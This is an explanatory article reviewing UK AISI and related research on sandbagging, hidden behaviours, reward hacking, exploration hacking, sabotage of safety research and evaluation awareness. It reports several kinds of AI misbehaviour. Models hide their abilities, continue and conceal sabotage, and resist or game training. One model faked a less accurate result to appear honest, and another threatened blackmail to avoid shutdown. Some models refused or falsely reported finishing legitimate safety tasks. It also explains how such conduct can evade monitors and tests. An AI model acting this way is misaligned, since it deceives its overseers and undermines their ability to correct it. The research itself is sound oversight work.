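The blue team began by reading transcripts, by hand and with AI tools. In an earlier practice game against simpler models, they had caught a sandbagger this way because its mistakes were obviously intentional. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar. On one question, it made a mistake that a weak model might easily make. The question listed various objects, including five trombones and four chairs, and asked how many were musical instruments. With the password, Cedar gave the right answer, 11. Without it, Cedar wrote a numbered list of the kinds of object, remarked that chairs were not instruments, and answered 8, the number of lines in the list.

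The same reading also made benign models look like sandbaggers. An AI tool flagged Baobab partly because its score of 49.9% on the science questions was so close to half that it might have been deliberate. Yew was a copy of the trusted Llama-3.1-8B with added layers that did nothing, but the team became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable than the reference. Asking the models about themselves or trying to trick them into confessing did not help either, because the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the benign models did.

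The team based most of its first-phase verdicts on prompt-based elicitation, which means varying the prompt to see whether the model can do better. It tried worked examples and 16 different system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Some of these, such as Bible verses, should not have helped an honest model, but they often did. Several benign models gained more from new prompts than Cedar did, and since each model responded to different prompts, the trusted model was a poor guide to what was normal. An eight-point gain on the hacking puzzles correctly made the team suspicious of Oak, but many of its other accusations were wrong.

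Linear probes were arguably the best method of the first phase. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. Baobab's harmless verbal habits also raised its scores, and Maple looked deceptive only because the team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations. The probes did not work on Oak. The team discovered this during the game, when it told Oak to sandbag and the scores did not rise, so it ignored Oak's scores.

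For each test, the team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus, solving a problem correctly. Cedar's scores rose, most of all on the tests where it had been hiding the most ability, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was hiding abilities from 25% to 96%. The team did not have time to do the same with Oak on the hacking puzzles. It trained Oak on reasoning and programming problems instead, saw no improvement in its hacking, and wrongly became less suspicious. After the game, researchers trained Oak on one solved hacking puzzle, and its score rose by about 35 points.

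Broad sandbagging was easier to remove than narrow sandbagging. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and by 41 points on noughts and crosses. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had recovered hidden abilities in some earlier studies, but it did not do so in either sandbagger and lowered most scores.

Once the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, they tried a few more methods. They added random noise to a model's weights, which they thought might disrupt whatever was holding its score down. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of about 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they were not, but the difference was too inconsistent to be very useful. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Cedar and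 Oak had features related to errors and hedging. But the strongest feature in the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. An investigator who did not know which models were sandbagging might have mistaken this for evidence that Llama was.

### Why a rising score does not prove guilt

Suppose two models each score 50% on a science test, though both know enough to score 60%. One deliberately gets some questions wrong, while the other is honest but tends to lose marks by rushing to an answer. A single worked solution stops the first model from failing on purpose and teaches the second to take the problem in steps. Both now score 60%, so an evaluator who sees only the scores cannot tell which model was hiding its ability.

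Something like this happened with Baobab, which gained 10 points on the science questions after training and so stayed under suspicion. The trusted model also gained 10 points on some of the reasoning problems. A rise that makes a model appear to be sandbagging can therefore be as large as the smallest amount of sandbagging that the rules counted. The blue team also kept the best result from many rounds of training, which tends to inflate any model's score slightly.

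The problem gets worse if sandbagging is rare. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, two are sandbaggers. A training test exposes both, but it also produces a suspicious rise in one out of ten honest models. The test therefore flags the two sandbaggers and about ten honest models, so roughly five out of six flags are false.

None of this matters much if the tester only wants to know how capable the models are, because training reveals that both models in the example can score 60%. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the dangerous-capability tests themselves, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. But AISI points out that it is still worth knowing whether a model was sandbagging, because a model that deceives people about its abilities may deceive them about other things.

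The remedy also requires permission to train the model, which outside testers often lack. It needs a correct demonstration, and nobody can write a perfect answer to an open-ended research problem. Demonstrations from one model could also disrupt how another has learned to reason. Testers could instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own good attempts, but a model might resist by exploration hacking.

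### What a planted flaw can prove

The red team planted the sandbagging in this game, and a method that catches planted sandbagging may still miss sandbagging that arises naturally. The failures are therefore easier to generalise than the successes. For example, Cedar shows that a model can sandbag without leaving visible traces in its answers.

The game may have been unfairly difficult for the blue team, so its failures need careful interpretation. Cedar learned directly when and how to do badly, so it never had to reason about it. A present-day model that started sandbagging by itself would probably have to work out which tests mattered and how badly to do on them, and it might do this in written reasoning that a monitor could read. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, an informal commentary on the paper, say that their result is compatible with such monitoring catching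 many cases today. Cedar may also have no notion of itself as a sandbagger, which would make it hard to extract a confession and perhaps harder to find signs of deceit inside the model.

The test may also have been too easy. A password lock is something like a reflex, and a single correct demonstration was enough to restore full performance. A model with a reason to hide its ability might perform well whenever it seemed to be in training and go on sandbagging elsewhere. The recovery from one demonstration is the paper's most encouraging result, but it is also the one that depends most on the lock resembling real sandbagging.

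Taylor and Bloom wanted to test a model that better understood what it was doing, but the one they had, codenamed Willow, was not ready in time. They invited other researchers to experiment on it. UK AISI has released the models used in the exercise, along with transcripts, and FAR.AI built an online version in which anyone can play the blue team.

The exercise was also small, with ten models across the practice and final games and one blue team, and its tests had clear right answers. The team can't play again with the same models because it now knows which ones were sandbagging. Training exposed both sandbaggers in the final game, but a method that works only half the time would expose both in a quarter of such games.

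Planted flaws are the right thing for evaluators to study when the threat is deliberate sabotage. A malicious developer who wanted a model to fail safety tests would train it to do so, as the red team did. Outsiders might also manage to plant flaws. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that corrupting a model through its training data may be easier than researchers had believed.

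### More models and a different result

One way to get larger samples is to build many more models and have AI agents investigate them, since an agent can start afresh each time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, the model behind Cedar and Oak. Most of the researchers came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation, and further training had made it reluctant to admit the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

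The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, had the suspect model continue them as plain text, and passed the results to the agent. The next two best tools were also black-box methods. Methods that used the model's internals did less well, and one meant to steer its internal activity towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the suspect models began admitting to faults they didn't have.

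This looks like the opposite of UK AISI's result, in which questioning failed and probes showed promise. Much of the difference probably comes from what the investigators were looking for. None of the 14 behaviours was sandbagging on capability tests. A model that flatters people will do so in conversation, and one that favours Russia will show it when asked the right question about foreign policy. A sandbagging model gives wrong answers, but honest models also get answers wrong.

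The scoring also differed. Every AuditBench model had a hidden behavior, and the agent could make ten guesses, so a wrong guess was penalized little. The blue team, by contrast, lost largely because it flagged models that were hiding nothing. AuditBench is therefore good evidence about which tools help an investigator who already knows that something is wrong, but weak evidence about whether those tools can show that a model is hiding nothing.

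The studies agree on two points. First, investigators can have useful evidence and still fail to use it. The blue team had a correct signal about Cedar from its probes and set it aside, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored good tools or drew the wrong conclusion from their results. Second, the way a flaw got into the model affects how easy it is to find. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs against models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2% against models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training. If results vary this much between two ways of planting the same 14 flaws, they could vary at least as much between planted flaws and natural ones.

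### Letting a flaw grow

UK AISI's other approach has been to make the flaw more natural. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) argue that a good model organism should have a likely and dangerous flaw, acquire it in a way that could plausibly happen in practice, and take few resources to make. A password lock takes few resources, but a developer is unlikely to create one by accident.

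They therefore turned to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to collect its reward without doing the task. A model learning to program, for example, might write code that makes the tests pass whether or not its solution is correct. Anthropic had found that models which learned to cheat in its training environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Outsiders could not check this because they lacked Claude's weights and the details of its training. Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family.

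The researchers set programming problems that models could cheat on in three known ways. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt did not mention the cheats, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described them. The two Olmo models learned to cheat in both versions, while the two GPT-OSS models learned to cheat only when the prompt described the cheats.

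The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. A small Olmo model, one of the most misaligned, behaved badly in an average of 12.8% of cases across six tests. Most of that came from one test of whether it would frame a colleague, which it did in 65% of cases. After a second run of the same training, the figure on that test was 39%. A comparison model trained the same way but with the cheats disabled also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating may not explain all of the increase. In two of the four models, misalignment rose after they were trained on the documents but before they could cheat, which Anthropic had not seen in its own experiment.

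Some of the apparent misbehaviour in small models was confusion. The original marking scheme worked for Claude, but it counted gibberish and misunderstood questions from small models as misalignment, so the team replaced it with a stricter one. The team also found that telling a misaligned model it was being tested improved its behaviour more than telling it to behave well. The samples were small, but if the effect is real, such a model would look safest during testing.

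Anthropic had reported that a model is less likely to become misaligned if it is told during training that cheating is allowed. UK AISI's version of this experiment was inconclusive. A reader noted that the instruction to cheat had produced the most misalignment on average, and Golechha and colleagues agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

Later work outside government also failed to reproduce the strong form of Anthropic's result. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model on varied tasks that allowed cheating. One suggestion in the discussion of their work was that models that have already learned to reason at length are less likely to become misaligned. The low rates in UK AISI's GPT-OSS models fit this suggestion, but nobody had tested it properly.

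UK AISI has also released these models, along with the documents and the programming problems. The models are closer than Cedar to something that might happen in a real company. But they are worse for testing detectors, because researchers can't be as sure how much misalignment there is to find as they can with a planted flaw.

### Models that resist training

The auditing game did not settle whether a model could resist training. The Alignment Team had asked for model organisms of exploration hacking, and researchers outside the institute built them. Jang, Falck and colleagues, who described theirs in *Exploration Hacking* (2026), came mainly from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and worked with supervisors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

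These model organisms exploit a basic feature of reinforcement learning. In one common method, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 1/8, so training makes the successful attempt more likely. If all eight fail, they all score the average of zero, and training strengthens none of them. A model that never tries its best can therefore keep its ability hidden however long training continues.

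Jang and colleagues trained models to hide their abilities on biosecurity questions and AI research tasks. The models kept their scores low throughout reinforcement learning while still performing well on related work. In an earlier study of password-locked models, though, reinforcement learning had mostly recovered the hidden ability. Resistance to reinforcement learning matters because evaluators may turn to this method when they have no correct answers to show the model.

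The defences worked better than might have been expected. Monitoring the models' reasoning or actions detected the resistance, and so did adding noise to their weights, which had been very unreliable against Cedar and Oak. Training the models on harmless examples of good work quickly restored the hidden abilities. This is consistent with the auditing game, but here too the researchers had planted the behaviour, so it may be shallower than resistance a model developed by itself.

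Jang and colleagues also tested whether current frontier models would think of holding back. Given enough information about their training, some explicitly reasoned about doing so, and they did this more often when they had picked up the information from their surroundings than when the prompt supplied it. Jang and colleagues concluded that these models could already reason their way to such a plan, and that the main thing they lacked was the tendency to act on it.

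## Testing whether models sabotage safety research

UK AISI's Red Team has tested several models shortly before their release to see whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly sabotage research meant to constrain its successors. Unlike in the auditing game, where a referee knew which models had flaws, nobody knew beforehand whether these models were flawed.

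UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a blog post from November 2025, lists some ways a model could sabotage safety research, including weakening a guardrail, putting a subtle bug in the software that monitors other models, and corrupting the next model's training data. For example, suppose a company asks its assistant to write 5,000 conversations that will teach a new model to accept being switched off. In 300 of them, the assistant has the model talk the user out of switching it off, and the user thanks the model. Staff read a sample of 50, find about three odd ones and assume they are careless mistakes. The new model then resists being switched off slightly more than it should, and it may later help train its successor.

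Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and generating data. In a risk report on the model, Anthropic defined sabotage to include altering the results of safety research, even inadvertently. UK AISI looks for deliberate sabotage.

### A simulated job at Anthropic

The test uses Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. In Petri, one language model (the evaluator) simulates the environment of the model under test (the target). The evaluator reads a description of a scenario, writes the target's system prompt and sends the target messages as a user would. If the target opens a file, the evaluator makes up the contents. The target can therefore damage a simulated research project without harming a real one.

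In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that an evaluator with little guidance tends to reveal that the scenario is a test. It invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake results and did not behave like a real user. The team therefore built a scaffold, a fixed set of tools and a detailed system prompt, to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and copied its tools, its pattern of requests and the way it manages long conversations. In the simulation, the target is "Claude Internal", a version that Anthropic's researchers use.

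Each scenario combines four choices:

- The aim of the research. Some aims concern safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, less quick to report people to the authorities, or different in its values. Others are ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics.
- The method. The target might write training data, summarise the results of experiments, or choose a monitor to flag suspicious activity.
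- Whether the research would change the target itself or another model. UK AISI calls the first case a replacement threat.
- Whether the target works alone or with a user.

The researchers can vary one choice and keep the rest the same to see what affects the target's behaviour. They picked the safety aims because early versions of two Claude models had reacted unusually to them.

In the main scenarios, the evaluator is also instructed to find misalignment. It should convince the target that the task is against the target's interests, without provoking an outright refusal, and see whether the target secretly sabotages the task. This makes the test harder to pass but sometimes stranger. For example, the evaluator turned a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training a model to do pupils' homework instead of teaching them, which some targets refused.

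The evaluator can also rewind the conversation and try another approach, so one scenario may produce several branches. Suppose the target refuses in the first of three branches, says in the second that this looks like a test, and does the work in the third. The refusal rate is 0% if the researchers count only the last branch, 100% if they count a refusal in any branch, and about 33% if they average over branches. Souly and colleagues report these measures separately.

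A language model then grades each transcript, using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in that scenario, and people review the transcripts it flags. The grader is hard to calibrate because the researchers have no confirmed case of sabotage to show it. Reviewers can correct its false alarms, but they will not catch sabotage it missed because they see only flagged transcripts. The grader could miss a model like the sandbagger Cedar, whose deliberate mistakes looked like those of a weak model.

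### No sabotage, but many refusals

The first round, described in the blog post, tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in collaboration with Anthropic. The full paper, dated April 2026, adds OpenAI's GPT-5. The evidence on GPT-5 is more limited because the researchers could read the Claude models' written reasoning but not GPT-5's, and they did not include GPT-5 in their tests of whether models can recognise an evaluation. The paper describes five sets of scenarios but does not give the total number of scenarios.

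Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. The grader flagged a few transcripts, but in every one that people checked, the tested model had made a poor choice for an apparently reasonable purpose. The researchers' best guess was that it had occasionally misunderstood the scenario, though they could not completely rule out sabotage.

Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot did, however, often refuse to help. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 did not show similar refusals. Whether a model refused depended most on the aim of the research. When it refused, a model might say that self-preservation was sometimes valid and worth keeping, or that models should be free to report wrongdoing. It might also object to taking part in its own training, or say that a change to a model already in use needed approval from people at Anthropic. Removing the threat that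 the model would be replaced made no overall difference to the refusal rate, so the models were not mainly protecting themselves.

Some refusals were less open. Models working alone had a tool for reporting that they had finished, and Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often used it without attempting the task. The system then prompted them to continue, and after two or three prompts they sometimes reconsidered whether the work was harmful and did the task.

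The researchers had the same problem in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text describing the test scenarios because the research involved deception. In another project, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models being tested would say they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after the researcher added a file explaining why the research mattered, and the Opus 4.5 snapshot refused even with the file.

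A refusal is much safer than sabotage because the researchers know the work hasn't been done. Refusals could still slow safety research if companies come to depend on models to do it. They also make the sabotage result harder to interpret, because a model that refuses a task can't sabotage it. These two models refused most often in the scenarios that might be most likely to prompt sabotage.

### Giving a model someone else's sabotage

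The second round largely avoided this difficulty. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published on 27 April 2026, reports results from 297 scenarios in which the target model worked entirely alone. The institute tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, as well as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. None of them sabotaged research spontaneously, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help.

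UK AISI also introduced a continuation test, which starts after the sabotage has begun. Another model writes a realistic history in which an assistant plans and starts to sabotage safety research. The researchers cut the history off partway and give it to the target model as its own previous work. For example, the history might show the assistant deciding to leave the most dangerous cases out of a safety test and writing a program that removes them. The target can restore the missing cases and tell the user, or keep removing them.

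Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. These figures cover only active sabotage, so Opus 4.7 may still have sometimes failed to notice or report the problem.

UK AISI then compared the models' private reasoning with what they told the user, in cases where the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model actively continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. If these proportions held for all the sabotage the models continued, concealed sabotage would make up about 4.6% of Mythos Preview's runs and 0.15% of Opus 4.6's. On that rough estimate, Mythos Preview concealed sabotage about 30 times as often as Opus 4.6, though it continued sabotage about twice as often.

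Although no model started the sabotage itself, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* called the contrast troubling. In its system card for Mythos Preview (the report a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic said it was disappointed, but thought this was a fairly narrow weakness in how the model responds to text inserted as its own earlier output. The card gives the same figures as UK AISI without naming the tester. It also says an earlier version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases, so the rate fell during development.

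Anthropic's view has some merit, since a language model learns to continue text the way it began, so a history of sabotage may lead to more sabotage. However, this doesn't explain why Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing so much more often than Opus 4.6 did. UK AISI was uncertain about the cause.

The test also has some practical relevance even if no model ever starts sabotage by itself. A company may have one model take over a task from another, and would want the second model to correct any sabotage by the first. UK AISI thought models that continue sabotage might be more likely to start it in situations the tests do not cover, but it did not know whether this was true.

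### A third round changes some of the figures

UK AISI has since tested later Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reproduces the institute's account of one of these rounds. The institute had made the simulated environments more realistic and repeated the tests on the release versions of the older models. Opus 5 did not sabotage research in the ordinary scenarios, and it actively continued sabotage in only 2 of 1,482 samples. The results of the continuation test in the two rounds were:

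| Model | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | Not reported | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Not reported | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | Not reported | 0.1% |

Mythos Preview's rate fell by three-quarters. This could be because the release version behaved better than the snapshot, because the environment was more realistic, or because all the models now used a high level of reasoning. The results do not distinguish between these explanations, so comparing models within a round is safer than comparing rounds. In July, Mythos 5 stood out even more than Mythos Preview had in April, continuing sabotage eight times as often as Mythos Preview under the same conditions. Newer, more capable models did not necessarily behave better, although Opus 5 was newer still and had the lowest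 rate.

The figures for concealment are even harder to compare. In July they were 15.6% for Mythos 5, 5.0% for Mythos Preview and 1.6% for Opus 5. Opus 5 continued the sabotage only twice, and 1.6% cannot be a share of two cases, so the July percentages must have a different base from those in April. Mythos Preview's apparent fall from 65% to 5% may therefore mean little.

The refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. In July, Opus 5 never fully refused to help with safety research, but it partially refused in 11.1% of cases. Opus 4.7 partially refused in 18.1% of cases and Mythos Preview in 7.7%, though both had almost never refused in April. The April figures presumably left out most partial refusals. In its own, simpler test, Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview refused in 18% of cases. Most of these refusals were partial, with the model offering to do the parts it considered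 safe.

Apart from GPT-5, all the models in these rounds came from Anthropic. The scaffold imitates an Anthropic product, so it may be less realistic for models from other companies. The testing may also miss some Anthropic models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September 2026 that the company had not given the institute its newest model before release.

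### What zero out of 297 means

A model that never sabotages anything would produce no sabotage in 297 scenarios, but so, quite often, would a model that sabotages one task in 500. To see which rates the result makes unlikely, let p be the probability of sabotage in each scenario. If the scenarios are independent, the probability of seeing none in 297 is (1 − p)²⁹⁷. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

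(1 − p)²⁹⁷ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/297) ≈ 0.01.

A true sabotage rate above about 1% would therefore be surprising. But even at 1%, a company that gave a model 10,000 safety tasks could have about 100 cases of sabotage.

The bound is also valid only if the graders catch all sabotage. If they catch only half of it, the upper bound on the true rate doubles to about 2%.

The scenarios are not independent either, because they combine a limited set of aims and methods and all run on the same scaffold. A model that doesn't sabotage one request to reduce self-preservation probably won't sabotage another that differs only in method. Suppose, for illustration, that the 297 scenarios consist of 27 situations with 11 variations each, and that a model treats all variations of a situation alike. The test would then have only 27 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 10.5%. Running each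 scenario many more times would not solve this, because it would mostly add evidence about the same 27 situations.

More importantly, the researchers chose the scenarios rather than sampling them at random from the work models do inside companies, so even a correctly calculated bound would apply only to tasks like those tested.

This kind of bound does not apply to a model that sabotages research only when it expects to succeed. If a model like this thought it was being watched throughout the test, it would not sabotage anything, so the results could not show how often it would do so elsewhere. UK AISI acknowledged after the first round that its method might miss such a model. It proposed searching harder for situations in which models fail, while keeping those situations realistic.

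Tests of a model's ability to hide sabotage provide some indirect evidence here. In SHADE-Arena, one of Anthropic's own tests, researchers tell a model to complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without making a monitor suspicious. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 succeeded in roughly 4% to 5% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning. A model this bad at hiding sabotage when told to should rarely expect to get away with it, at least if it judges its own abilities correctly. This evidence will become less reassuring as models improve, and Mythos Preview already succeeded considerably more often.

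A model can also compromise safety research without trying to undermine it. In checks for deliberate underperformance, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had used administrator access to find the correct answers to an AI research task. The model trained near-perfect predictors on those answers, then submitted a less accurate one because a near-perfect score might look like cheating. This was one case in a sample of 1,000 transcripts. The model was trying to look honest rather than to make future models less safe, but its result would still have misled a researcher who trusted it. UK AISI's scenarios do not cover this behaviour or other kinds of sabotage, such as misleading a company's decision-makers.

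### Whether models know it is a test

All of these results depend on models behaving in the simulation as they would in real use. Souly and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test, and by asking models directly to tell tests from real use.

Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that the situation might not be real more often than any other model, in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the Opus 4.5 snapshot were 12.7% and 17.1%. These mentions don't necessarily reflect a firm belief, since models often raised the possibility and later reasoned as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could see much less of its reasoning.

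The researchers wanted to know how models recognise a test, so they separated clues in the environment, such as a simulated file with an implausible date, from clues in the task, such as a request to make a future model easier to switch off, which few users would make. They took logs of UK AISI staff using Claude Code for ordinary work, had a language model summarise the task in each log, and ran the same tasks through their scaffold. If a model can distinguish these simulations from the original logs, the clues must come from how the simulation plays out, since the tasks match. If it can distinguish only the sabotage scenarios from the logs, the clues probably lie in the tasks.

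In one version of the experiment, a model received two transcripts side by side and had to pick the one more likely to be a test. In the other, it received a single transcript, presented as its own conversation so far, and had to classify that conversation as a test or not.

The scaffold did well on ordinary tasks in the side-by-side comparison. The Opus 4.5 snapshot, the most accurate of the three Claude models, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most models did worse than chance. Sonnet 4.5 also judged transcripts from the original Petri more test-like than those from the new scaffold 74% of the time. However, models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, often explaining that the situation was unusually sensitive or high-stakes.

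Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real logs, while each model judged simulations it had produced itself. Opus 4.5 might therefore have noticed a difference in writing style rather than a flaw in the simulation.

UK AISI concluded in November 2025 that it had mostly dealt with clues in the environment that a task was simulated. But by April 2026, Mythos Preview could tell real logs from simulations of the same tasks 78% of the time, and Opus 4.6 could do so 76% of the time. In July, Opus 5 reached 95%. Better prompts explain part of the increase. UK AISI had found questions that drew out more of this ability and raised Mythos Preview's own score to 84%, so the earlier scores may have understated what models could do. Under the same conditions, Opus 5 still scored 11 points higher than Mythos Preview.

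Over the same period, models did not generally become more likely to mention that they might be in a test. Opus 5 did so in 9.8% of the ordinary scenarios, which UK AISI attributed mainly to its more realistic environments. A model's silence is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed a test, since Opus 4.6 never mentioned the possibility in the April scenarios but could recognise simulations about three-quarters of the time when asked.

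Anthropic has looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 5, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. While auditing expenses, an early version of the model noticed that it was about to count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would note the overlap, but its final answer didn't mention it. According to Anthropic, the tool's descriptions at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The descriptions could be wrong, but if they are right, a model can take a test into account without writing about it.

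It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model talked about being tested significantly more than its predecessors, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. However, the company had so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

Clues in the task are harder to remove, because a test of whether models sabotage safety research has to involve safety research. Souly and colleagues argue that this need not invalidate the results. If a model treats every sensitive task as a possible test, it should do the same when a company gives it that task for real, and so should behave the same way. I think this is right as long as the model can't distinguish the simulation from real use. A model that can identify a simulation from its environment 95% of the time could behave well in simulations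 and differently in real use.

Records of real, high-stakes work would help with these tests, but UK AISI's logs are of everyday programming. Anthropic has begun using such records in its own tests. For Opus 5, it selected 163 real sessions that offered particularly good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work, and had the model continue from them. An outside institute could run the same test only if a developer shared its internal records.

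## Measuring when and why models act without permission

In one UK AISI test, an employee asks an AI assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to send it in 14% of trials. The model may have strategically held the email back so that the purchase would go ahead, or it may have blundered, for example by stopping to ask a question when there was no time for one. The 14% figure fits both explanations, although a company would respond to them very differently.

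*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) includes this test as one of 11 designed to help tell such explanations apart. The same argument applies to more dramatic behaviour, such as a model interfering with an attempt to shut it down. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found wording that could lead a model to do almost anything. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping everything else the same helps to distinguish the two.

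Many earlier experiments had no such comparison. In July 2025, UK AISI researchers complained that tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it, often relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, they compared the field to 1970s research on sign language in chimpanzees, which had read too much into a few striking episodes. In a well-known Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the milder options one by one. Aengus Lynch, who led the work, defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like. The experiment shows that a model can resort to blackmail, but not how often it would or why.

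### Twelve changes to the surroundings

Järviniemi and colleagues studied "unsanctioned behaviour", in which a model acts on its own in a way people would disapprove of. They avoided the word "misaligned" because it implies that the model's values differ from people's, and they wanted to find out whether that was true. In one scenario, a model that picks out important messages for a chief executive can hide a message recommending that the company discontinue the model. In another, a model reviews the work of copies of itself and can recommend their release despite evidence that they cheated. A second language model then checks each transcript against a specific description of the bad behaviour.

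The researchers varied 12 features of these scenarios:

| Group | Factor | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal |
| Strategic | Goal conflict | Whether people's aims clash with the model's |
| Strategic | Threat | Whether the model faces replacement, a milder threat or none |
| Strategic | Oversight | Whether someone will apparently review its actions |
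| Strategic | Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything |
| Strategic | Reasoning privacy | Whether people can supposedly read its reasoning |
| Non-strategic | Instruction against misalignment | How firmly the prompt forbids acting against people's wishes |
| Non-strategic | Independence instruction | Whether the prompt encourages acting alone or consulting people |
| Non-strategic | Reasoning instruction | How the prompt tells the model to think about the task |
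| Non-strategic | Filler | How much irrelevant material the scenario contains |
| Non-strategic | Date | When the scenario takes place |
| Non-strategic | Reasoning tag | The label around the model's written reasoning |

The strategic factors should matter to a model that works out which actions serve its goals. AISI chose them to test long-standing theories of misalignment, which predict that almost any goal gives an AI agent reason to seek certain things, such as its own survival. Järviniemi and colleagues admit that deciding which factors count as strategic is a judgement call. A goal instruction counts as strategic, for example, but it would also affect a model that simply obeys its prompt.

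For each trial, a program chose the value of each factor at random. One trial might combine a threat, no oversight and a date in 2024, and the next might combine no threat, no oversight and a date in 2026. Over many trials the other factors average out, so researchers can attribute any remaining difference between trials with and without a threat to the threat. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

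### From a coefficient to a probability

To estimate the effect of each factor, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a Bayesian generalised linear model, a statistical model of this form:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))))

P is the probability that a given AI model takes the unsanctioned action in a given environment. F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the 12 factors. Each function c turns a factor's value into a coefficient, which is positive if that value makes the action more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. The intercept, b, sets the starting level for that model in that environment. When the researchers analysed several models and environments together, they gave each pair of model and environment its own intercept but assumed that the factors had the same effects across pairs. The formula uses the exponential function, exp, to convert the total into a probability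 between 0 and 1.

The Bayesian analysis starts with very weak assumptions about the coefficients and updates them with the data, so it produces a range of plausible values for each coefficient as well as a best estimate.

If b is −2.94 and every other term is zero, the model takes the unsanctioned action 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19. Adding a threat with a coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds to 2 to 19, because exp(0.69) is about 2, and the probability rises to 9.5%. If the prompt also contains a warning with a coefficient of −1.39, the odds fall to a quarter of that, and the probability drops to about 2.6%. If the model already took the action half the time, the same threat alone would raise the rate to 67%.

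The researchers preferred odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four points.

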